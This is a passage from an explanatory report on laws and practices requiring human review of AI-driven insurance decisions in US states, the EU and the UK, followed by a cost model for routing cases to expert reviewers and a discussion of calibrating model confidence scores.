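| Colorado HB26-1139 | Denial | Before the denial is issued | Licensed or regulated professional competent in the clinical issues | Not stated | Description of the process to state agencies; audit logs | January 1, 2027 |
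| Indiana HB 1271 | Downcoding | Reviews the medical record before the downcoding | Any employee or contractor | Not stated | AI use in downcoding and in adverse prior authorization decisions | July 1, 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Denial, delay, modification | Makes the decision to deny | Licensed physician or health professional | Reviewer must evaluate the clinical issues | Reviewer's credentials; yearly share of denials aided by AI | June 11, 2026 |

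National Law Review gives July 1, 2026 as the effective date for all of Iowa's law, but the statute applies the rules on reviewers' specialties, signed reasons and attestations only to requests made from January 1, 2027. Colorado's effective date was conditional because a referendum petition could have sent the act to voters in November 2026.

### Review without independence in Oklahoma

Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 shows how little a duty to review can require. According to Mondaq (2026), the proposed bill would have barred AI from being the final decision-maker without prior review by a "qualified human professional". But it did not require the professional to exercise independent judgment or stop them from relying on the AI's output.

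Under that wording, a nurse could satisfy the bill by opening a recommended denial, seeing that the form was complete and approving it before it took effect. In Utah, she would break the law if the AI's recommendation were her only reason for approving the denial. Two Pennsylvania bills would go further by requiring the reviewer to document an assessment of the patient's records and to exercise judgment independent of the AI's recommendation. The Pennsylvania House tabled its version in May 2026.

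Oklahoma's bill appears not to have become law. National Law Review still described it as pending on July 2, 2026, but the state's constitution requires regular sessions to end by the last Friday in May. Because this was the second session of a two-year legislature, a bill that had not passed by then would normally lapse. Becker's list of laws enacted in 2026 does not include the bill, but this is weaker evidence because the list also omits Indiana's law.

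The independence that Utah requires is hard to observe, because a reviewer who agrees with the software may have thought about the case carefully or not at all. Georgia's rule about the order of events requires less but is easier to enforce. A good statute would probably include both requirements and also require a record of what the reviewer looked at.

### One denial in Colorado and Iowa

Suppose that in February 2027 a rehabilitation physician asks an insurer to approve inpatient rehabilitation for a stroke patient and marks the request urgent. On Monday the insurer's software moves the request to the standard timetable. On Thursday it recommends a denial, on the grounds that the patient could recover with therapy at home.

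In Colorado, the new law's approval rule does not apply on Monday, because changing the timetable is not a denial, though the state's other rules on utilization review still apply. On Thursday, a licensed clinician who is competent in stroke rehabilitation must review the denial and approve it before the insurer issues it. The review must include the plan's terms of coverage. The clinician need not be a physician, so an experienced rehabilitation nurse might qualify.

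In Iowa, the insurer needs a physician in the same or a similar specialty on Monday, because moving an urgent request to the standard timetable is a downgrade, and only such a physician may decide to downgrade a physician's request. The insurer needs one again on Thursday to decide on the denial and sign the reasons, which the insurer sends to the treating doctor with the attestation. If the treating doctor asks to discuss the case, the insurer must arrange the discussion within seven business days of the notice of denial. No one who took part in the first decision may conduct the appeal.

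The first review therefore moves from the end of the process to the beginning, where an insurer may have no clinicians. The insurer could hire physicians to check the timetable changes, but it would be cheaper to stop the software from moving urgent requests to the standard timetable.

If the software recommends a nursing facility instead of a denial, Iowa's law clearly applies, because a nursing facility is a lower-level service. Colorado's law refers only to a "denial of coverage", so an insurer might argue that it has approved care, just not the care requested. Treating this as a denial would be safer, since the patient will not get the rehabilitation her doctor asked for.

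Iowa's law is stricter about who reviews a decision and Colorado's is stricter about records, so an insurer that uses a single process in both states would need physician reviewers who meet Iowa's requirements and logs that meet Colorado's.

### Federal rules for Medicare

State laws on coverage decisions generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, which follow federal rules set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Under rules in force since 2024, a plan that expects to refuse a request wholly or partly on medical necessity must first have it reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health professional with expertise in the field of medicine that the service calls for (42 CFR 422.566). Because the rule covers partial refusals, a plan cannot avoid review by approving a cheaper service instead.

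When making the decision, the plan must also consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes (42 CFR 422.101). CMS told plans in February 2024 that they could use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but that an algorithm would not comply if it decided from a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. If a model predicts that most patients leave rehabilitation after 14 days, for example, the plan cannot end a particular patient's stay on day 14 for that reason alone. CMS revises these rules often, so insurers should work from the current text, not a summary.

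The law firm Reed Smith judged that California's law goes further than the CMS guidance. California explicitly bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care, while the federal rule requires an expert to review a refusal before the plan issues it.

CMS has also brought prior authorization to some services in original Medicare, which the government runs itself. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot started in six states in January 2026, with private companies using AI to help review requests. When CMS announced the pilot in June 2025, it said that licensed clinicians would make any final decision that a service did not meet Medicare's requirements.

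According to the California Department of Insurance, federal regulations under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also prohibit discrimination through tools that support decisions about care, including prior authorization software. Insurers covered by the rule must keep looking for such discrimination and reduce the risk of it. The rule does not require a person to make the decision, and a plan could have a clinician sign every denial and still violate it.

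### Property and casualty claims

A health insurer, a motor insurer or both may pay for the care of someone injured in a car crash. Iowa's rules on specialist reviewers apply to many health plans, but not to workers' compensation or the medical payments cover in motor policies. Whether a physician in the right specialty must review a refusal can therefore depend on which policy covers the care.

Laws that require a person to decide are much rarer for motor and home claims. Florida's House Bill 527 died in the Rules Committee in March 2026. According to Mondaq, it would have allowed AI in claims processing only as an assistive tool and prohibited decisions to pay or deny a claim based solely on AI. Including payments would have been a mistake because it might have ended straight-through payment of small claims, which helps customers and carries little risk for them.

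New Jersey's narrower bill, A5494, would stop insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a homeowner, motor or flood claim (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). The penalty would be up to $5,000 per violation, so an insurer whose software unlawfully denied 2,000 claims could owe up to $10 million. The bill was still a proposal in September 2026, and no state appears to have enacted an equivalent for home and motor claims.

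A ban on final denials by AI would also leave a gap, because many disputes over home and motor claims are about the amount. If software prices a $9,000 repair at $6,000, the insurer has not obviously denied anything, but the customer is $3,000 short. Legislators in Indiana and Illinois dealt with a similar problem in health insurance by writing rules for downcoding, where an insurer changes a billing code to one that pays less.

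Insurers can object that a mandatory reviewer adds cost and delay without changing their responsibility for denials. The policy is a contract, so a customer can sue whether an adjuster or a model refused the claim, and regulators can punish unfair claims handling in either case. The objection has some merit, especially for simple factual questions. If a policy lapsed in March and the crash happened in May, an adjuster who checks the dates again will rarely add much.

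The sponsors of the health laws have in effect replied that responsibility after the fact is not enough. In the press release *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* (EIN Presswire, 2026), Senator Lisa Cutter of Colorado said that AI was denying people life-saving care without human oversight. Senator Tina Orwall of Washington argued that only physicians should deny care, because they take an oath to do no harm.

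Not all of these arguments apply to property claims. Adjusters take no such oath, and a wrongly denied roof claim is seldom life-threatening. Cutter's factual claim is hard to assess even for health insurance, since few insurers in the NAIC's survey were using AI to deny requests. The point about timing does apply. A right to sue helps only the customers who use it, and a family with a flooded house may accept a wrong denial because it cannot wait or doesn't know that the exclusion has an exception. If most wrongly denied customers never complain, the insurer is not held accountable for every denial.

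This is a reasonable argument for requiring an adjuster when a denial depends on judgment, such as whether a leak was hidden or a driver was at fault, but a weaker argument for requiring one on every denial.

### Whether federal action has displaced these laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to bring those challenges, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026).

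An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The administration would need a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) found no indication by June that the White House had sued a state or withheld money from one over an AI law. Congress had stalled, and leading members of both parties had criticised a new draft bill in the House. The White House had also said it would not target state laws that protect consumers, and a state could plausibly describe a rule on insurance denials as one.

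The closest thing to a test has been in Colorado, where a federal lawsuit is delaying enforcement of the state's general AI law, SB 26-189. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026) says that the suit does not affect HB26-1139, the law on health insurance denials. We have seen no sign so far that the federal campaign has displaced any of the seven laws in the table, and insurers would be unwise to delay preparations for January 2027 in the hope that it will.

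An older federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), limits these state laws much more. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA generally keeps state insurance law from applying to these self-funded plans, and the Illinois law on downcoding expressly excludes them. State law can therefore guarantee a human decision to a patient in an insured plan but not to one in a self-funded plan, even when the same insurer uses the same software to refuse the same request from both.

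## Where EU and UK law requires human involvement

Insurers in the European Union have to combine three sets of rules that cover different systems, with no equivalent of Iowa's rule that a physician in a similar specialty must decide a denial. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone, in every line of insurance. The AI Act adds detailed duties of human oversight, but the only insurance uses it lists specifically are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. For most other AI in insurance, EIOPA has explained how supervisors should apply older insurance law.

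The AI Act's insurance entry is about who gets cover and at what price, whereas US states have legislated mainly about refusals of treatment.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the customer objects.

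The prohibition has three exceptions. An insurer may let software decide alone if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Germany has used the second exception in Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which lets insurers' software decide alone under an existing policy when the customer gets what they asked for.

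An insurer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human review therefore happens after the refusal, and only if the customer asks. Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be an underwriter or a physician, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough.

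The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so an insurer that could easily have asked an adjuster to decide may struggle to show that automation was necessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this test, and insurers should check whether the wording has changed. The contract must also be with the person concerned. When two cars collide, the driver who was not at fault often claims against the other driver's insurer, with which she has no contract. If software alone refuses her claim, the insurer needs her explicit consent or a law that permits the automated decision.

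The rules are stricter still for health data, which life underwriting and injury claims nearly always use. Software may make a decision based on health data without human involvement only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if an applicant cannot get cover any other way. An insurer that relies on consent would be safer offering an underwriter's decision as an alternative.

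### When a score counts as the decision

An insurer might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign every refusal. The SCHUFA judgment makes this risky.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency predicts how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

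Article 22 applies only to a decision that is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The dispute was about whether producing a score could be a decision. The CJEU held that it could, because the score played "a determining role". The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its method under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a method it did not know.

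Suppose a motor insurer pays an outside company to score claims for fraud and refuses nearly every claim that scores above a threshold. By the Court's reasoning, the outside company may be making the decision. If so, it needs its own exception and must be able to explain the score to the claimant.

The judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too heavy. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score could therefore be a decision at one insurer and only advice at another. The case also involved separate companies, so it does not settle what happens when an underwriter uses a model run by the same insurer.

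Even so, an insurer whose underwriters refuse almost everyone the model rejects would struggle to distinguish its position from the banks'. The underwriters may agree with the model because it is right about these applicants, but the insurer would need other evidence that they reach their own view, such as records they requested or rejections they overturned.

### What the AI Act covers in insurance

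The AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and its Annex III lists the uses that qualify. The insurance entry covers AI that assesses risk or sets premiums for individual people in life and health insurance. A model that prices motor cover, estimates repair costs from photographs or refuses a home claim generally falls outside this entry. A model that refuses a claim on a private health policy generally does too, although a separate entry may apply if the insurer decides on healthcare benefits on behalf of a public authority.

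Which products Annex III covers is still in dispute. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classification, which Lehtmets (2026) says deal with motor and home insurance as well as life, health, long-term care and personal pensions. PensionsEurope (2026) responded by asking the Commission to remove personal pensions, because Annex III does not mention them. This is a good argument, because guidelines can only interpret the list in Annex III, not add to it.

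William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the draft excludes fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit scoring, but not from the one for life and health insurance. A life underwriting model that also looks for signs of fraud would therefore remain high-risk, and only a separate system with its own purpose could fall outside the category.

Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, told members of the Actuarial Association of Europe that the guidelines matter to actuaries because they will determine whether life and health pricing models come under these rules. Earlier Commission guidelines exclude some systems that use established methods, such as linear or logistic regression, from the definition of AI. Many insurers price with such models, so the oversight rules might apply to one life insurer but not to a competitor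 that prices the same product with an older technique.

A provider can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming forms. The provider must document this assessment and show it to the authorities on request. The provider cannot make this argument for a system that profiles people, and a model that scores an applicant's health almost certainly does.

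### Oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override an output or stop the system. The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the user to carry out. The oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

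Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. An insurer that builds its own life insurance pricing model is both provider and deployer, so it must comply with both articles. An insurer that buys a model must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

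Neither article requires a person to approve each refusal. A life insurer could let a model refuse applicants automatically while an underwriter monitors the refusals and can reverse or halt them. Whether that is enough is a matter of judgment, and for refusals of life cover it may well not be. The Act does not require a licence or a specialty, so competence will depend on the task. An engineer may be competent to notice that the model has stopped working properly but not to judge whether an applicant's heart condition justifies a refusal. Authority also matters, and an underwriter who needs a manager's permission for every override arguably lacks it.

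Life and health insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, and describe in that assessment how people will oversee it.

### The new date for high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and several compliance pages still give that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change what either article requires, and National Law Review warned companies not to treat it as a general pause.

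A system already in use before the cut-off date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. Many insurers refit their pricing models to new claims data every year, so they will have to decide whether a refit is a significant change. New coefficients probably aren't, but new types of data about applicants might be.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, including claims software and motor pricing tools, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty, so a company no longer has to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course could therefore satisfy the literacy rule without giving an overseer the competence that Article 26 requires.

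### What EIOPA expects of other insurance AI

EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) does not cover high-risk systems, so it matters mainly for motor and home pricing and for most claims handling.

The Opinion does not bind insurers, since EIOPA issued it under a power to build a common approach among supervisors. But it interprets laws that do, above all the Solvency II Directive, which requires an effective system of governance and internal controls. A supervisor could not penalise an insurer only for departing from the Opinion, but it could penalise one whose controls over a claims model were so weak that they breached Solvency II, and it would probably use the Opinion to judge those controls. From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to look at how supervisors are applying the Opinion.

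An insurer should start by assessing how much each system could affect customers and the company. Factors include the number of customers, the sensitivity of the data, how far the system acts on its own and whether the law requires the insurance. Expectations are very limited for a system with little impact, such as one that files internal documents, and higher for a model that refuses motor claims by itself.

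The Opinion divides responsibility for oversight. The board is responsible for the company's overall use of AI and must know enough about it to understand the risks. Compliance and audit staff check that the use is lawful, and the data protection officer checks how the systems process personal data. The actuarial function, which every insurer under Solvency II must have, is responsible for controls on AI in its area, such as models used to calculate reserves. It also gives an opinion on the overall underwriting policy, so it should be aware of a motor pricing model even though no actuary looks at individual quotes. Insurers may also appoint an AI officer or a committee. They can outsource oversight tasks but remain responsible for them.

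In its Opinion, EIOPA expects these controls to last from the system's design to its retirement, with written roles and a procedure for escalating problems. Staff need training suited to their jobs, and their oversight should help to find and reduce bias. The Opinion does not require an adjuster to read a claim before software refuses it.

The weakest part of the Opinion is its advice on systems that nobody can fully explain, such as software that assesses images. EIOPA suggests that more human oversight can make up for the missing explanation. It can help when the overseer has other evidence, for example when an adjuster inspects a car that the software has assessed from photographs. An adjuster who has only the same photographs and an unexplained figure would find it hard to spot an error.

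The delay to the AI Act also means that its oversight duties will not apply to AI systems used for life and health insurance pricing until December 2027. The Opinion's detailed guidance doesn't cover these systems either, because in August 2025 the Act was due to cover them a year later. Solvency II and the GDPR still apply, and a cautious insurer could also follow the Opinion, since EIOPA wrote it to be consistent with the Act.

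### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Applying this test requires considering, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A signature alone is therefore not enough, and an underwriter who relies mainly on a risk score will need to show more than an underwriter who worked from the medical evidence. SCHUFA was decided after Brexit, so UK courts do not have to follow it, but this test addresses much the same problem.

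Unlike the EU, the UK now generally allows insurers to leave significant decisions entirely to software if they provide safeguards. Insurers must tell customers about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. They do not first have to show that automation is necessary for a contract.

Health data is again an exception. Software may make a significant decision based even partly on such data in only two cases. In the first, the customer has explicitly consented to all the processing of personal data on which the decision is based. In the second, the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, or required or authorised by law, and the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a public-interest condition written for insurance, so a UK life insurer may be able to automate these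 decisions without relying on consent.

The 2025 Act does not define meaningful involvement, though ministers can make regulations about it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, so steps before an insurer's final letter may also count. Insurers should check whether the ICO has issued a final version before relying on the draft.

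Evidence from recruitment suggests that this test will surprise some companies. Many employers told the ICO that their software only supported human decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. Insurers describe their own systems in much the same way, and Imsirovic of AM Best has seen little documentation to support that description.

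Insurance rules apply alongside data protection law. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK insurers treat customers, requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. A customer can rely on this standard whether an adjuster or software refused the claim.

### An automated life refusal and an automated motor refusal

Suppose a woman with diabetes applies online for life insurance, and a model refuses her because of her medical answers. The same insurer's software refuses a claim for a damaged car because the driver wrote that he was delivering food, which his policy excludes. Nobody at the insurer looks at either case.

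| Rule | Refusal of life cover | Refusal of the driver's own damage claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Applies; health data requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Applies; the contract exception may be available |
| EU: AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Do not apply |
| EU: EIOPA Opinion | Does not cover it | Covers it |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Apply; extra conditions for health data | Apply; allowed with safeguards |

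In the EU, the model's refusal of life cover is lawful only if the applicant gave valid explicit consent or a suitable law permits it. If she consented, she can ask for a person to intervene. An underwriter might then read a letter from her specialist showing that her diabetes is well controlled, and offer cover at a higher price. From December 2027, the insurer must also assign a competent person to oversee the model and must tell her that it uses a high-risk system. She still has no general right to have an underwriter look at her application before the model refuses it.

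The motor refusal also falls under Article 22, because it denies the driver a payment he claims under his contract. If the insurer can show that automation was necessary, it may refuse the claim automatically but must give him access to a person. He might explain to an adjuster that he had finished work and was driving home. The AI Act's oversight articles do not apply, but a supervisor following the Opinion would expect strong controls over a system that refuses claims on its own.

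The insurer could instead have an underwriter and an adjuster decide these cases, using the software's output as advice. If they examined the evidence and were free to disagree with the software, Article 22 would no longer apply to either refusal. The AI Act would still apply to the life model, because its purpose is to assess an applicant's risk, whoever makes the final decision. The Opinion would still cover the motor software.

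If the crash also injured the other driver, the insurer would find it much harder to justify refusing her claim automatically, because she has no contract with it and her claim depends on medical records. In the EU, the insurer would need her explicit consent or a law that permits the decision in the public interest, and the UK's rules on health data lead to nearly the same result. An insurer that automates motor claims should therefore send injury claims to an adjuster before refusing them, even if it lets software refuse claims for damaged cars.

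## Choosing which cases an expert must see

An insurer's routing rule sends some cases to an expert and lets the rest proceed without one. For example, an insurer might send injury claims to an adjuster and let software handle claims for damaged cars. Few insurers have enough experts to review every case, so the rule also determines which cases nobody will check for errors.

A sensible rule asks four questions in order, and a case goes to an expert at the first "yes":

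1. Does the law require a person to make or review this decision?
2. Could an error do severe or irreversible harm?
3. Is review likely to save more than it costs?
4. Has the case come up in a random sample of everything left over?

The first question is which cases the law requires an expert to review, because those need review whatever it costs or saves. A health insurer in California, for example, needs a licensed professional for every denial based on medical necessity, however accurate its software is.

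The insurer should consider severe harm before cost because cost calculations are least reliable for severe errors. These errors are rare, so the insurer has little data on how often they happen, and the loss is hard to price. A useful test is whether a payment six months later would put the customer back where she was. It would if the insurer had underpaid a car repair by $3,000, but it might not for a stroke patient, who may never recover the use of her arm after missing weeks of rehabilitation. If a later payment would be enough, the case can go on to the question about cost. The insurer should also write a short list of severe outcomes, such as refusing urgent treatment, cancelling cover or accusing someone of fraud. Without a list, managers tend to add cases until the experts have too little time to review them properly.

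The sample mainly serves to provide information about errors in cases that would otherwise go through without human review, and it is the only regular source of that information. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, recommend that people check some of the answers to which the software gives high confidence scores, because a rise in errors there is a sign that its performance is getting worse. The selection has to be random, since reviewers who choose for themselves will pick files that look odd. A 2% sample still misses about 98% of the errors in the group, so it cannot replace expert review of risky cases.

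### Approvals and denials

Most routing rules are stricter about denials than about approvals. Many US health laws require this, and a wrong denial usually hurts the customer more than a wrong approval does.

The same logic applies to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. For illustration, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, gave a missed warm day 100 times the weight of an expert review and a false alarm three times the weight. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to the expert when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance is above 33%. A health insurer could likewise set a lower threshold for reviewing a decision to deny an operation than for reviewing a decision to approve an extra session of physiotherapy.

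But an insurer that reviews only denials will miss wrong approvals, because customers may complain about a wrongly denied claim but almost never about one that was wrongly paid. In Roy and Singh's underwriting test, the model without its critic wrongly recommended cover in 3.6% of cases and wrongly recommended refusal in about 2%, so an underwriter who checked only the refusals would have missed the more common error.

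Wrong approvals can hurt customers too. The restaurant that told its insurer it served no alcohol might get a cheap policy, only for the insurer to dispute its claim after an accident. In health insurance, a wrong approval can lead to an operation the patient didn't need.

Fraud makes the problem worse because people can learn the rule. If software pays any claim under $1,000 that comes with a clear photograph, a dishonest repair shop will send in a lot of claims for $950. The error rate among small claims then rises, although the insurer's past data still show it as low. An insurer can respond in several ways:

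- It can sample approvals at random, so that nobody can predict which claims an adjuster will open.
- It can add up payments by claimant, repairer, clinic and bank account, and send the case to an adjuster when the total passes a limit.
- It can run fraud checks before it pays, since money is hard to get back from a fraudster.

Investigators need a deadline for reviewing suspicious claims, because a long delay can harm an honest claimant as much as a refusal.

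### When review is worth its cost

For cases that neither the law nor the risk of severe harm sends to an expert, the insurer can compare expected costs. Let:

- p be the chance that the AI is wrong
- L be the loss if its error stands
- d be the chance that the expert corrects an error
- f be the chance that the expert spoils a correct decision
- M be the loss from a spoiled decision
- c be the cost of the review

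Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, some errors survive, the expert spoils some correct decisions, and the insurer pays for the expert's time:

expected loss with review = p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fM + c

Review pays when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

pdL − (1 − p)fM > c

The first term is what the expert saves by correcting errors, and the second is what the expert loses by spoiling correct decisions. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

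p = (c + fM) / (dL + fM)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a review costs $45 and an uncorrected error costs $8,000. The expert corrects 60% of errors but spoils 3% of correct decisions, and each spoiled decision costs $2,000. Then dL is $4,800 and fM is $60, so the break-even p is 105/4,860, or about 2.2%. If the AI has a 5% chance of being wrong, a review saves $138 on average. If it has a 1% chance, a review loses about $56 on average. Even a free review would lose money at 1%, because the expert would save an average of $48 by correcting errors but lose $59 by spoiling correct decisions.

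The break-even point moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Change to the invented example | Break-even p |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% |
| An error costs $800 | 19.4% |
| An error costs $80,000 | 0.2% |
| The expert corrects only 30% of errors | 4.3% |
| The expert spoils 6% of correct decisions | 3.4% |

An insurer therefore shouldn't use one confidence threshold for everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a similar formula for checking the fields that software reads from financial documents.

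Simpler rules often assume that the reviewer is always right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold that depends only on the cost of a person's time and the cost of an error. With the invented numbers, this rule would send a case to the expert whenever p was above 45/8,000, or about 0.6%. Every case with p between 0.6% and 2.2% would get a review that cost more than it saved.

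Yu and colleagues used simulated reviewers to test how much the reviewer's accuracy matters. Their model was right on about 93% of the days that the routing rule sent for review, so a reviewer had to be right more often than that to help. Without review, overall accuracy was 92.7%. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The simulation did not account for real reviewers probably doing worse on hard cases. Insurers have to estimate d and f from cases their own experts have reviewed.

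The cost of review depends partly on what the reviewer receives. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In places where both methods met the error target, reviewing only risky categories of cases cost a median of 8.0 times as much as combining those reviews with checks of AI flags if each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much if each took 10 minutes. Insurance files are different, but software that points to the suspect page should make reviewing them cheaper too.

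L is the hardest input to agree on because it depends on whose loss the insurer counts. If an insurer counts only its own money, wrongly denying an $8,000 claim looks like a gain of $8,000 unless the customer appeals or sues. Under the formula, wrong denials would then not be worth finding. L should therefore include the customer's loss, and someone who isn't responsible for the claims budget should approve the figure.

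### Estimating the chance that the AI is wrong

The AI's own confidence may be a poor guide to p. If a model reports 98% confidence in a denial, the implied p is 2%, but that figure may be too high or too low. The model's confidence may also be about as high for bad answers as for good ones.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models for the first problem, on tasks that included loan approvals. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed a case to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. Averages can hide errors in a model's confidence. GPT-5-mini put its accuracy at 80% on average and was right 78% of the time, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments.

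The models also differed in how high the risk of error had to be before they referred a decision to a person. Some tended to decide without referral even when they were right little more than half the time, while others usually referred decisions even when they were right 90% of the time. Telling one small model that an error was four times as bad as a referral barely changed its behaviour, though a similar instruction helped GPT-5-mini much more. Newer models may do better, but an insurer should still set the threshold for referral outside the model.

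The second problem, which is easier to miss, is that a model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, and still be useless for routing. For example, if a model reports 90% confidence on every claim and is right on 90% of them, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives no basis for choosing which claims to send to an expert.

Alves and Vermeersch asked a small language model to score its own answers to 10,705 questions. The scores looked well calibrated, with an average gap of 7 percentage points, but the model used only eight different values and ranked right answers above wrong ones barely more often than chance. No cutoff score picked out a group of answers that was 90% accurate. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state could pass 62% of answers without review at 95% accuracy. The study used one model, mostly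 on reading comprehension, so the exact figures won't carry over to insurance claims.

To calibrate a model's scores, an insurer needs a few thousand decided cases with answers it can trust. It is better to have experts decide the cases again without seeing the AI's answer, because the decisions on file aren't reliable enough. If a reviewer accepted a wrong output, the file records it as correct.

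The insurer then groups the cases by the model's confidence score and counts the errors. If the score was 98% for 1,000 claims and the experts find 70 errors, p for that group is 7% rather than the 2% implied by the score. In the invented example, each review saves about $235 when p is 7%, whereas 2% is just below the break-even point.

With enough cases, the insurer can fit a curve instead of using groups. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a score s into a probability:

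p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A + Bs))

The insurer chooses A and B to match the errors in its decided cases. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, this reduced the classifier's average gap from 22 percentage points to less than one. Fitting can't fix a score that ranks cases badly, because two claims with the same score still get the same p. The insurer should fit approvals and denials separately and test each curve on cases more recent than those used to fit it.

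Estimating a small error rate takes a lot of data. If experts find 10 errors in 500 cases, the best estimate of p is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. That includes the break-even point of 2.2%, so the insurer can't tell whether review saves more than it costs. It could keep reviewing such cases until it has more data.

Calibration also fails on unfamiliar cases, because the curve describes only cases like those in the data. When Alves and Vermeersch tried their classifier on six new sets of questions, the answers it accepted at the same threshold were 88% accurate instead of 95%. Even with the best new threshold, it could accept only 21% of answers at 95% accuracy, down from 62%. Similarly, a pricing model that treats an electric car as a petrol car may report high confidence because it cannot detect the difference.

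An insurer can add a separate check for how far a case lies from the training data. Yu and colleagues treated p as at least 50% for any case that was too far from it, which sends the case to an expert if an error costs more than twice as much as a review. At ten other river stations, this check flagged every day as too far from the training data, so experts reviewed everything and the check did not help choose between cases. Reviewing everything was a safe fallback, and it was the cheapest policy at eight of those stations, assuming the reviewer never made a mistake.

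An insurer entering a new market or dealing with its first major flood should expect something similar and have experts available. A distance check will also miss changes that don't affect how the files look. If labour prices at repair shops jump, photographs of dented doors will look the same, but the software's estimates will be too low. Reviewing a random sample of cases can reveal this problem.

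### Whether there are enough experts

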